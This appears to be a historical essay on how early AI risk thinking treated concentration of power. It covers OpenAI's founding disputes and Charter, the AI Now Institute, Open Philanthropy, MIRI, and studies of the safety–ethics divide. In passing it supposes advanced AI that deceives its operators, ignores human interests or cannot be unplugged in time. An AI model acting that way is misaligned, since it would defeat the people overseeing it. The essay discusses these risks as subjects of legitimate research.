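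In February 2016, Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, explained the remedy in March, writing that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check. In April, Musk said that the founders had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI. This concern about a private company arose independently, and it hardly appears in what Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Shulman wrote before 2014.

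The founders also feared misalignment. Altman wrote on his blog in 2015 that a superhuman machine might wipe people out because it did not care about them. Musk later said that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously enough, so he objected to Google partly out of concern for safety. Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence*, and their promise to benefit "humanity as a whole" is close to Bostrom's common good principle.

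Within a month the founders had changed what they meant by distribution. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything might help someone careless to build a dangerous system. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing helped with recruitment for now. Musk answered "Yup". Bostrom's paper on openness set out a similar trade-off three months later. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promised in its official filings for 2016 and 2017 to distribute "AI's benefits". OpenAI could keep that promise while being the only company that controlled the AI.

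### Who would control OpenAI

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that general AI would take billions of dollars of computing, more than they could raise as a charity. They discussed starting a company and had to decide who would run it. According to OpenAI's account, reported by The Decoder, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. In late August Shivon Zilis, who was passing messages between the two sides, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of a general AI. Musk found this very annoying and suggested that they go and start a company.

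On 13 September, Musk proposed that he get four board seats in return for his investment and that Brockman, Sutskever and Altman have three, which would give him 57% of the votes. He wrote that "this will change quickly", since he expected the board to grow to about sixteen directors, which would reduce his share to 25%. But he also wanted a rule that nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. An eighth director would therefore need six of the seven votes, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked any new director and kept his majority for as long as he liked. He may not have noticed this, since he ended by saying that he was very tired.

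A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their warning that the structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create such a dictatorship, and argued that it therefore made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk stopped his funding the same day and left the board in February 2018.

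The two engineers in this exchange worked out, with no social scientist involved, that a promise to use power well is worth little if nobody can enforce it. Bostrom had mostly left this point aside when he wrote about companies. The engineers' thinking about states was much less assured. In the autumn of 2017, an ethics and policy adviser suggested to OpenAI's leaders that the laboratory could help companies, and eventually governments, to coordinate. According to a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima, Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council.

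The New Yorker's account of the same plan, which thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16* quotes at length, is harsher. Jack Clark, later OpenAI's policy director, recalled that the aim was to set up a prisoner's dilemma in which it would be dangerous for any nation not to pay. Page Hedley, a lawyer and, according to The Org's *Page Hedley*, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, was aghast at the thought of selling the technology to Putin. The leaders dropped the plan after several employees talked of quitting. Brockman says he was never serious about it. If the account is right, people who feared a dictatorship by one company were willing to start an arms race among states to fund their effort to prevent it. In this case, training in law or politics does seem to have made a difference.

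### The Charter

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, commits the company to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". This too reflects an independent concern. But the wording is weak. It restricts what OpenAI will enable, which applies more naturally to power gained by a customer or a government than by OpenAI itself, and "unduly" lets the company decide how much concentration is acceptable. The Charter also says OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, but the public has no seat on the board and no way to sue to enforce that duty.

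In the charter's best-known clause, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. Typically, this would apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI says it worries that a competitive race could leave developers "without time for adequate safety precautions".

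In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, such a promise to stop and help could reduce the chance of disaster to zero when two teams are racing. The leader cuts its precautions only because the follower would otherwise overtake it, so it can take every precaution if the follower is certain to stop and help. The promise has to be believable, however, and a third team that has not made it would force the leader to hurry again.

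The commitment to assist a rival also works against the Charter's clause on power. If the second-best laboratory gives its staff and computers to the best one, that project ends up further ahead of everyone else than before. The Charter reconciles the two aims by promising help only to a "value-aligned" project, and it leaves OpenAI to judge which rivals qualify. Musk might not have accepted DeepMind as such a project in 2018.

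The Charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough, which gives it a reason to race. The Charter does not repeat the 2015 phrases about liberty and individual wills.

### Who wrote it

OpenAI names no author for its Charter, and credits two years of work with feedback from many people inside and outside OpenAI. The best-documented contributor is Dario Amodei, who had a doctorate in biophysics and joined from Google in mid-2016. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's investigation, Amodei's notes show that he argued for the "merge and assist" clause. The Wall Street Journal's reporters say he was annoyed when Brockman, who had contributed less to the Charter, discussed it on a podcast. Both stories come at least partly from Amodei's side, and he now runs a competitor.

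There is no clear evidence that Clark or Brundage, who both worked on policy at OpenAI, drafted any of the Charter. Clark, as OpenAI's director of strategy and communications, presented it to a committee of Congress nine days after its release (Clark, 2018). Brundage was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute until 2018 and then joined OpenAI's policy team. He could have been one of the Charter's outside readers.

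Their influence is easier to see in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. OpenAI had predicted in its Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, recorded on the day of the announcement, Brundage said that OpenAI wanted to make such decisions an explicit norm among laboratories. He also called the distinction between short-term and long-term AI problems "super overblown" and admitted that he had helped to spread it, which was a small but clear change of mind. Clark said that people in AI were realising it was a political technology, and here the policy staff took up a concern with power that the engineers already had.

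### One politics, two predictions

Much of the founders' language in 2015 would appeal to libertarians, including its references to individual wills, the spirit of liberty, and many independent agents holding one another in check. Peter Thiel, one of the best-known libertarians in Silicon Valley, was among the donors. A libertarian has reason to fear a single controller of the most powerful technology in the world, whether a state or Google.

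OpenAI is a problem for the political-composition explanation, which says that libertarian founders overlook private power. A defender could reply that libertarians sometimes overlook it and sometimes fear it, but that would weaken the evidence for the explanation. Suppose that on the strict version a libertarian founder has a 90% chance of overlooking private power, and that on the rival view, where politics makes no difference, any founder has a 45% chance. A libertarian who overlooks it then favours the explanation by 90 to 45, or 2 to 1, and one who fears it counts against the explanation by 55 to 10, or 5.5 to 1. If a looser version gives a libertarian only a 50% chance of overlooking private power, one who fears it counts against the explanation by just 55 to 50, but one who overlooks it favours the explanation by only 50 to 45. The looser version is therefore easier to reconcile with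 OpenAI, but it gets almost no support from the founders who did overlook private power.

It is better to claim only that politics affects which remedy people favor more than whether they see a danger. Libertarians who rely on competition to restrain companies would be alarmed if they expected one company to escape it altogether, as Musk and Altman expected of Google. A libertarian would respond by spreading the technology or starting a rival firm, while a social democrat would want a regulator or public ownership.

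The founders started a rival laboratory, but Altman also told Musk in 2015 that they would "aggressively support all regulation", and was preparing a public letter on the subject. Bostrom's remedy, a global authority with the power to tax, fits the narrower claim even worse.

The founders' party politics do not help explain their fear of an AGI dictatorship either. Altman has long supported Democrats, as has the donor Reid Hoffman, while Brockman later gave $25 million to a committee that supports Donald Trump. In 2017 they shared the fear despite these differences. The founders also all knew Google's engineers and what it paid them, and they had seen it buy the laboratory most likely to succeed. Earlier writers had no such company to observe, which explains the difference between them and the founders at least as well as politics does.

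Musk and Altman just qualify as insiders, because Musk had funded AI risk research in 2015 and Altman had written about the subject. So people already in the field, some of them comfortable with libertarian language, raised the danger that libertarian founders are supposed to have missed.

### Fear and self-interest

All of this may have been a sales pitch, since the belief that Google must not win is useful to anyone who wants to build a rival to it. The mission helped OpenAI hire people it could not pay as much as its competitors did, and Altman told Musk that DeepMind's counter-offers did not have "do the right thing" on their side. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground".

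The objection is strongest against Musk, who warned of one mind ruling the world and then asked for a majority stake in OpenAI. After his talks with the other founders failed, he endorsed a proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, as the only path with any hope of matching Google. Altman also used fear to seek funding. According to the New Yorker, he told American intelligence officials in the summer of 2017 that China had launched an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. When they asked for evidence, he said he had "heard things".

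"Honest Thoughts" is harder to dismiss, because Sutskever and Brockman wrote it in private to Musk, who paid most of OpenAI's bills, and it lost them his funding. They offered to give up their equity and to make themselves easy to fire. Musk said he would be a fool to go on "providing free funding for you to create a startup". He had some reason to think so, because they would have gained from a board he did not dominate, and they admitted in the same email that they had not pressed the question of control while their own shares looked good enough. Their fear seems to have been real, but weaker than their self-interest for several weeks.

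Whether the warning about Google was sincere matters less to the political explanation than it might seem, because even an insincere warning would have been a poor way to win over the engineers OpenAI recruited in 2015 if they had seen a company's power as a normal result of the market.

### The promises since 2018

The founders had responded to the danger of one company's control by starting another company, and the pattern repeated. Amodei and nearly a dozen colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 to start Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each new laboratory makes a monopoly less likely but adds a competitor to the race. In the 2013 model, additional competitors increase the danger if the teams all know one another's capabilities.

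OpenAI loosened its own limits as it raised money. In 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the rest would go to the non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on the board following Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant, objected that the deal undervalued the non-profit. That June, as Microsoft was about to invest, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any merger, which undermined OpenAI's promise to merge with a safer rival. Amodei said that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". According to the New Yorker, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, though Altman does not remember this.

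In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The change removed the caps on profit and gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a 26% stake. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, has tracked. Directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and a committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair testified that it had formally asked for a delay twice.

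The new company also had to adopt the Charter, and 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* describes the promise to stop competing and assist another project as still binding. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it would carry out the promise. OpenAI kept competing after Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", which might seem to be when the promise would apply. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking the company to confirm that it stood by the commitment.

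The non-profit's loss of power is clearer. Since the restructuring, it is no longer set to govern any AGI that OpenAI builds. It can still appoint and remove the company's directors, but all except one of its own board members also sat on the company's board that September. OpenAI was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or earlier.

Musk sued over OpenAI's departure from the original non-profit and asked for $150 billion. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A month later, a federal judge dismissed a separate case in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). Two state governments now place the firmest limits on OpenAI's leaders, although Altman's plan of June 2015 gave them no role.

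In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few", almost exactly the phrase he had sent to Musk in December 2015. He adds that laboratories should not make the key decisions about AI alone, which goes well beyond a committee of five. But he does not repeat the promise to stop and assist, and mentions only periods when OpenAI may need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects. The Decoder points out that Altman contrasts control by a few companies with control by the public and leaves out a third possibility, a market with many providers. Under his framing, everyone could have access to a superintelligence that OpenAI still owns and can switch off.

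## AI Now: critics of corporate power who built a separate field

When Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched the AI Now Institute at New York University in November 2017, they worked for the kind of companies they criticised, Crawford as a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker as the leader of a research group at Google. OpenAI's founders had started a rival company, but Crawford and Whittaker wanted regulators, courts and organised workers to restrain existing companies. They came from outside the libertarian and transhumanist circles and made corporate power their main concern from the beginning, so their case fits the political explanation best.

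### The founders and their allies

Crawford was an Australian scholar of media and technology. Whittaker had a degree in rhetoric and had joined Google in 2006. In July 2016 they chaired a symposium with the Obama White House, where 100 experts discussed inequality, labour, ethics and health care, according to the AI Now Institute's *2016 Symposium*. The institute grew out of this event, so it began in the same year as Dafoe's group at Yale, but separately from it.

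Gershgorn (2017) reported in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger* that there was almost no research on how AI affects society, and that Crawford and Whittaker wanted to change this. The claim that there was almost no research was a little unfair to the computer scientists who had been holding workshops on fairness in machine learning since 2014.

NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* reports that Crawford said at the launch that the introduction of powerful new tools "is deeply connected to power". The institute's partners included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Its advisory board included the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which brings civil rights cases, along with a judge of California's Supreme Court and the Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. The institute's support for labour organising and regulation is harder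 to reconcile with libertarianism than its partnership with the ACLU, since a libertarian could also work with the ACLU.

### The 2017 report

The institute published its second annual report, *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), a month before the launch. The report made ten recommendations. The first was that public agencies responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education should stop using "black box" systems, whose decisions outsiders cannot examine. The report also recommended that companies test their systems for bias and errors before release, publish the methods and results, and keep monitoring the systems afterwards. It recommended that they hire experts from outside computer science and give them the power to make decisions.

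The report comes closest to discussing power concentration in its section on work. Employers were starting to use machine learning to hire, monitor and dismiss people, who often did not know how the software evaluated them. Campolo and colleagues warned that such software might replace bargaining between workers and employers, "increasing owner power under the guise of technical neutrality". This is an independent concern, because the software does what the employer bought it to do. The founders of AI risk research had written very little about ordinary employers using software that works as intended.

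### Project Maven and the Google walkout

Under Project Maven, Google built machine vision for the Pentagon's drone surveillance programme. Whittaker began organising against the contract inside Google in 2017, according to Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. The contract became public in March 2018. According to Belfield, 3,000 employees signed an open letter against the project in April; in June, Google said that it would not renew the contract and published principles for its use of AI; and in October, it withdrew from the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

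By then employees were opposing another project, Dragonfly, a version of Google's search engine for China that would let the government censor results and watch users. Two employees who circulated a letter against it wrote that protesting against one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November, 20,000 Google workers walked out over sexual harassment and discrimination. One of their five demands was a seat for an employee on the board of directors. Google agreed only to stop forcing employees who complained of sexual harassment into private arbitration. Facebook, eBay and other companies then did the same.

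The protests showed that employees could stop a profitable project when nobody outside the company could. They also showed the limits of this power, since Google gave up a contract and a legal procedure but no votes on its board. Whittaker left in 2019. She says Google forced her out, while the company says she chose to go.

### The 2018 report

Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) took up the workers' demands that December in *AI Now Report 2018*. They asked technology companies to put rank-and-file employees on their boards, protect whistleblowers, and let staff refuse work they considered unethical. They also wanted more money for lawsuits and labour organising. Their board proposal would have given employees some votes in running a company, whereas the windfall clause that Oxford researchers were developing at about this time would have shared a company's profits but left its directors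 in charge.

The report asked governments to expand the powers of the agencies that already oversee each industry, such as the Federal Aviation Administration. It argued that a single national body for AI safety would not know enough about hospitals, schools or courts. Bostrom, by contrast, wrote about a global authority, and Dafoe about options for international control. The approaches probably differ because they were meant for different dangers. An aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft but can do very little about a race between two states.

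Whittaker and colleagues did not think that obedient systems were safe, and one example in their report shows why. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had a program that recommended whether to detain or release immigrants, and the agency altered it to recommend detention in every case. A study of five lawsuits over other government systems found that often no official could explain a decision or correct an error in it. Contractors claimed that their software was a trade secret, though most judges ruled that constitutional rights outweighed these claims. Whittaker and colleagues therefore asked companies to waive trade secrecy when they sell to governments.

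AI Now concluded that AI systems "centralize power and insight in the hands of the few". Altman had used the same phrase in 2015. He proposed a new laboratory, while AI Now proposed regulation and unions, so their politics may have affected the remedies they proposed more than what they feared.

None of the twenty recommendations in the two reports mentions misalignment, as the political explanation predicts for a group whose founders had different politics. But none mentions AI races either, so AI Now could have supplied only half of what the Oxford and Cambridge groups added in these years.

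### The argument about distraction

Crawford objected to the older field before AI Now existed. In the New York Times in 2016, Crawford named Musk and Bostrom and complained that their warnings had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) made the argument to scientists in the Nature article *There is a blind spot in AI research*, writing that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

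Whittaker repeated the objection in 2023, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned that AI might destroy humanity. She told Fast Company that Hinton had not supported colleagues who took risks to oppose harmful projects, and that his warnings distracted from the "handful of corporations" that decide what AI does and whom it serves. She saw no evidence that large models have "the spark of consciousness", and pointed out that people can still unplug the servers.

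Her point about corporations is strong, but her point about consciousness doesn't address the argument she was answering. A system can pursue a harmful goal without being conscious, just as a chess program can win without enjoying it. Safety researchers disagree about whether people could unplug a much more capable system in time.

Whittaker also suggested that Hinton feared superintelligence because men like him would no longer be the most powerful beings. This is a psychological version of the political explanation, and Hinton is a poor example of it. He left the United States in the 1980s partly because he objected to military funding of AI. He therefore shared some of the Maven protesters' politics, but still came to fear machines that disobey.

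Safety researchers mostly replied that the two kinds of work help each other. The Future of Life Institute made this point about the 2016 White House meetings, where many speakers wanted to focus on the short term but raised problems that also matter in the long term. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. AI Now's own recommendations partly support this view, since testing before release, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers would help expose dangerous systems as well as biased ones. Other work carries over less easily. Auditing a hiring program for racial bias does little to show whether a more advanced system would deceive its operators.

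Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH, a Zurich research programme, over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read different accounts of the risks of AI in three online experiments. Even those who read dramatic warnings remained very concerned about present problems.

This is good evidence about the public, but Crawford and Calo were writing about researchers. People who worry about one problem can still worry about another, but a foundation that funds work on one has less money for the other. Testing their claim would require following grants and careers, and finding out whether the money that went to extinction risk would otherwise have gone to studies of bias. Much of it probably would not have gone there, since it came from donors who chose AI because of extinction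 risk.

### A new field or a change in the old one

Crawford and Whittaker never took up the study of long-term AI risk, so they were not newcomers to that field. They joined and enlarged AI ethics, which already had its own workshops and critics. There is also no sign that they caused long-term risk researchers to study governance. Bostrom won his policy grant in 2015, and Dafoe wrote to him because of AlphaGo. None of the four established outsiders whom Dafoe thanked in his 2018 agenda came from AI Now.

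The answer depends partly on whom we count as members of the field. In the invented example from earlier, a field grows from 20 people to 50, and the share who work on political risks rises by 30 percentage points, 15 from updating and 15 from entry. Suppose a separate institute has 10 more people, all of whom study power. If we count them as members of the field, 30 of its 60 people now work on political risks. The share has then risen by 40 points, 25 from entry and 15 from updating. Newcomers now seem to have caused most of the change, although nobody in the original field has done anything different.

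Belfield, writing from a centre for existential risk, described AI Now, OpenAI and the Leverhulme Centre as parts of one "AI community", and referred readers to AI Now's reports for a fuller history of its activism. Some people also moved between the groups. Gretchen Krueger, for example, assisted with the 2018 report and later worked on policy at OpenAI. But a shared interest in what companies do connects the groups only loosely, and whom people usually worked with is a better guide to whether there was one field or two.

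### How far apart the fields are

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* uses co-authorship to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics. Keyword lists and then a language model narrowed 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 about safety or ethics. The study classified a paper as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. It found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones.

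The study then linked people who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with a single paper. It found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. To interpret this we need to know what chance alone would produce, which we can work out from two of the study's other figures. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with one another, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. These percentages fit a set of 100 collaborations in which 47 are within safety, 36 are within ethics and 17 are between the two. Each collaboration has two places, and safety researchers fill 2 × 47 + 17 = 111 of the 200, or about 55%. If people chose partners without regard to field, the proportion on the same side would be

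0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.5

or about half. The real figure is far higher, so the separation is not an accident.

It is less clear whether this separation amounts to a schism. People write papers with others who study the same subject, so specialists in speech recognition and computer vision might look just as separate, but the study doesn't make such a comparison. In the network, 51% of authors had a mixed record. The percentages above don't allow for a third group, so the study must either omit these authors from this measure or assign each of them to a side.

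The study also finds that the two fields depend on a few people to connect them. Of the shortest co-author chains linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, 58.0% pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. But the figure was still 52.9% when the "safety" and "ethics" labels were shuffled at random within the same network. Most of this dependence therefore comes from the way AI researchers collaborate in general, with a few very prolific people at the centre. The distance between the fields is more telling. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

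Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what the fields study. They collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many from the websites of organisations such as GovAI, MIRI and Bostrom's institute. One of the researchers then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks.

They found seven subjects that both fields study:

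- systems whose workings people cannot explain
- badly specified requirements and capabilities
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- undisclosed training data
- conditions that differ from those of training
- malicious use

Ethics and safety researchers often have different aims when they study the same subject. In governance, for example, ethics researchers mostly ask who is liable for harm, while safety researchers more often focus on keeping systems reliable. Software that manages workers appeared almost only in ethics papers, and self-improving AI almost only in safety papers. Both lists of topics included power, but in different forms, since the safety categories included AI-assisted coups.

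Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of the two fields is becoming more alike, mainly because safety papers are moving towards ethics. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound similar. They also counted everything at the AI, Ethics, and Society conference as ethics, where both Belfield's paper and the prize-winning paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh appeared. Some of the overlap between the fields may therefore come from existential-risk researchers who published at an ethics conference.

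### What sorted people into two fields

The political explanation is about what the founders' field studied. AI Now supports a different claim, that a person's politics influences which field they join. People who distrust companies may all go into AI ethics while safety researchers carry on as before. If so, someone who counted both groups together would see more research on corporate power and wrongly conclude that new politics had changed the founders' field.

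Even this weaker claim competes with another explanation, that training, conferences and funding separated the two groups. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of technology, and alignment to control theory. It says that many current members of the alignment field came from effective altruism and the rationalist community. Each side has its own jargon and manners. When safety researchers went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed concerns about uncontrollable AI, their hosts felt they were being interrogated.

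Training cannot fully explain the split between the fields, because computer scientists work in both. Nine of the twelve conferences in the network study were general conferences on machine learning or language, where researchers from both fields publish. Separate conferences help keep the fields apart, but researchers first had to want to attend different ones.

The groups also had different funders. The MacArthur Foundation supported AI Now, according to the foundation's *AI Report Recommends Stronger Ethical Safeguards*, whereas Open Philanthropy paid for much of the work at Oxford. The Leverhulme Centre, funded by a general research charity, has studied both kinds of problem, which suggests that funders have some influence over how narrow a group becomes. But funders also choose groups whose views they like, so politics may have had some of its effect through funding.

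Politics alone would not have predicted which field people joined. Flynn ran for Congress as a Democrat and Leung had helped to run a campaign against poverty, yet both joined Bostrom's institute. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* observes that people on the left and the right are on both sides of the argument about uncontrollable AI, and argues that the main difference is how likely each side thinks such AI is.

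Whittaker's belief that the danger of superintelligence was "largely kind of made up" would have been enough to keep her out of the older field. She would have had no reason to join an institute that studied that danger, even one founded by trade unionists. Crawford's remark about affluent white men is better evidence that the founders put people off, because it concerns who was speaking as well as what they said. A more varied field might have attracted some of AI Now's staff and started to study employers and technology companies earlier.

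AI Now has since focused more on corporate power. Its 2023 report, *Confronting Tech Power*, attributed the dominance of the largest companies to their data, computing power and importance to governments. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, argued that companies use the promise of AGI and the race with China to avoid regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh, an insider, made much the same accusation about the race that year.

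## Insiders with money and insiders with doubts: Open Philanthropy and MIRI

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, and MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, were both in the field before 2016. If the political explanation were right, insiders like these would have kept seeing the same risks, and governance research would have struggled wherever the founders controlled the money.

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, a foundation started by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Altman had wanted Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, on his committee of five. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and ran Open Philanthropy, counts as an insider because he had helped fund the Future of Life Institute's AI grants in 2015. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November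 2025.

### Misuse and accidents

In 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI would become one of Open Philanthropy's main priorities. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he defined "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he explained why he wanted to fund work on it and estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years.

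The first danger on his list was misuse. Transformative AI might speed up the invention of other powerful technologies, which could serve "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions". He thought the damage could be nearly limitless and perhaps permanent. This is an independent concern, and "institutions" could include companies. Accidents, including misalignment, came next. He mentioned races only here, as a reason institutions might take too few precautions. He expected to do less about unemployment and inequality, because they would probably develop slowly and were less likely to cause a global catastrophe.

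The order of Karnofsky's list doesn't necessarily show which risks he considered most important, and he also wrote that misuse should not dominate people's thinking about AI. But he thought a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely because he expected people to take measures to prevent it. He added that if researchers found promising ways to prevent accidents, attention could usefully shift to misuse. Karnofsky could have reached this view whatever his politics, since the earlier calculation with p and q also implies that the less likely misalignment is, the more one should worry about what people will do with AI that obeys them.

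Open Philanthropy's earlier report on AI risk had listed weapons and "social control" ahead of misaligned machines. Karnofsky had held back because he assumed that AI techniques would change too much for such early research to be useful. He changed his mind because he came to think that transformative AI might arrive fairly soon, and because researchers described problems to him that they could already work on.

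A libertarian would have agreed with much of what Karnofsky wrote about government. He thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or worse, because it could slow down useful systems or drive research underground or abroad. He worried that people paid to study misuse would seek publicity and so bring on regulation too early. He still wanted policy institutions to study how governments, companies and researchers should act, even if they ended up arguing against regulation for the foreseeable future. AI Now would have given such institutions very different instructions, so here too politics may have mainly affected the remedies people proposed.

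### From MIRI to the funder

Luke Muehlhauser directed MIRI from 2011 to 2015 and later took charge of Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015), he told supporters that he had a passion for research and had accepted a research post at GiveWell, which then housed Open Philanthropy. He did not leave over MIRI's priorities. His staff profile at Open Philanthropy lists social science, animal consciousness and forecasting among the subjects he studied before he moved to AI governance. He had run MIRI while it concentrated on mathematics and now chose which lawyers, political scientists and former officials to fund, which is a clear case of updating, at least in the sense that he changed subject.

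Daniel Dewey, who had worked on technical safety at Bostrom's institute, also joined Open Philanthropy. In a talk to effective altruists, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, he turned to technical risks only after discussing "strategic risks", the dangers that arise from how governments and other powerful actors respond to advanced AI. He started with strategic risks because effective altruists had historically emphasised them less, a neglect that he, as an insider, was trying to correct.

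Muehlhauser gave a reason for spending cautiously on governance in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. It can be hard to know whether a policy would do good or harm. Stricter rules in America and Europe might make AI safer, for example, or they might give an advantage to countries with lower standards. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. On average it is worth 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its average value falls to

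0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20

units, or half as much. Muehlhauser had met this problem more often in governance than in technical research. A funder of any politics could therefore think that governance mattered and still find fewer grants worth making.

### A seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy agreed to give OpenAI $30 million over three years. In return, Karnofsky joined the board and, with one other director, oversaw OpenAI's work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this larger partnership, according to its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017).

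Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI widely, because keeping some discoveries secret might prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It expected that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy saw this as a reason to work closely with the people in charge, much as Dafoe later did at DeepMind, though someone worried mainly about power concentration might have seen it as a reason to restrain OpenAI.

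When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties make it hard to separate the funder's judgement from that of the people it funded.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016) describes a grant of $500,000 to MIRI, one sixtieth of what OpenAI got. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers doubted that MIRI's mathematics would do much to reduce the risk, especially if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. It gave the money partly because MIRI had recognised the problem of aligning AI with human values early. Yudkowsky's reputation as a founder still helped MIRI, but it did not give him control over the field's new money.

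### A think tank in Washington

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded $55 million over five years to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), its largest early commitment to governance. Muehlhauser investigated the grant. Jason Matheny, the centre's founding director, had been a researcher at Bostrom's institute and later ran IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* praises his attention to the risks of new technology, his interest in doing good cost-effectively, and his reputation among officials.

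Matheny's first team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court and a former Pentagon official who had worked on arms control. Another member, Helen Toner, had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of Dafoe's centre. Most of the team were newcomers with training in government, so their work would count as entry in the earlier calculation, but they were there because insiders had decided to pay for a policy centre.

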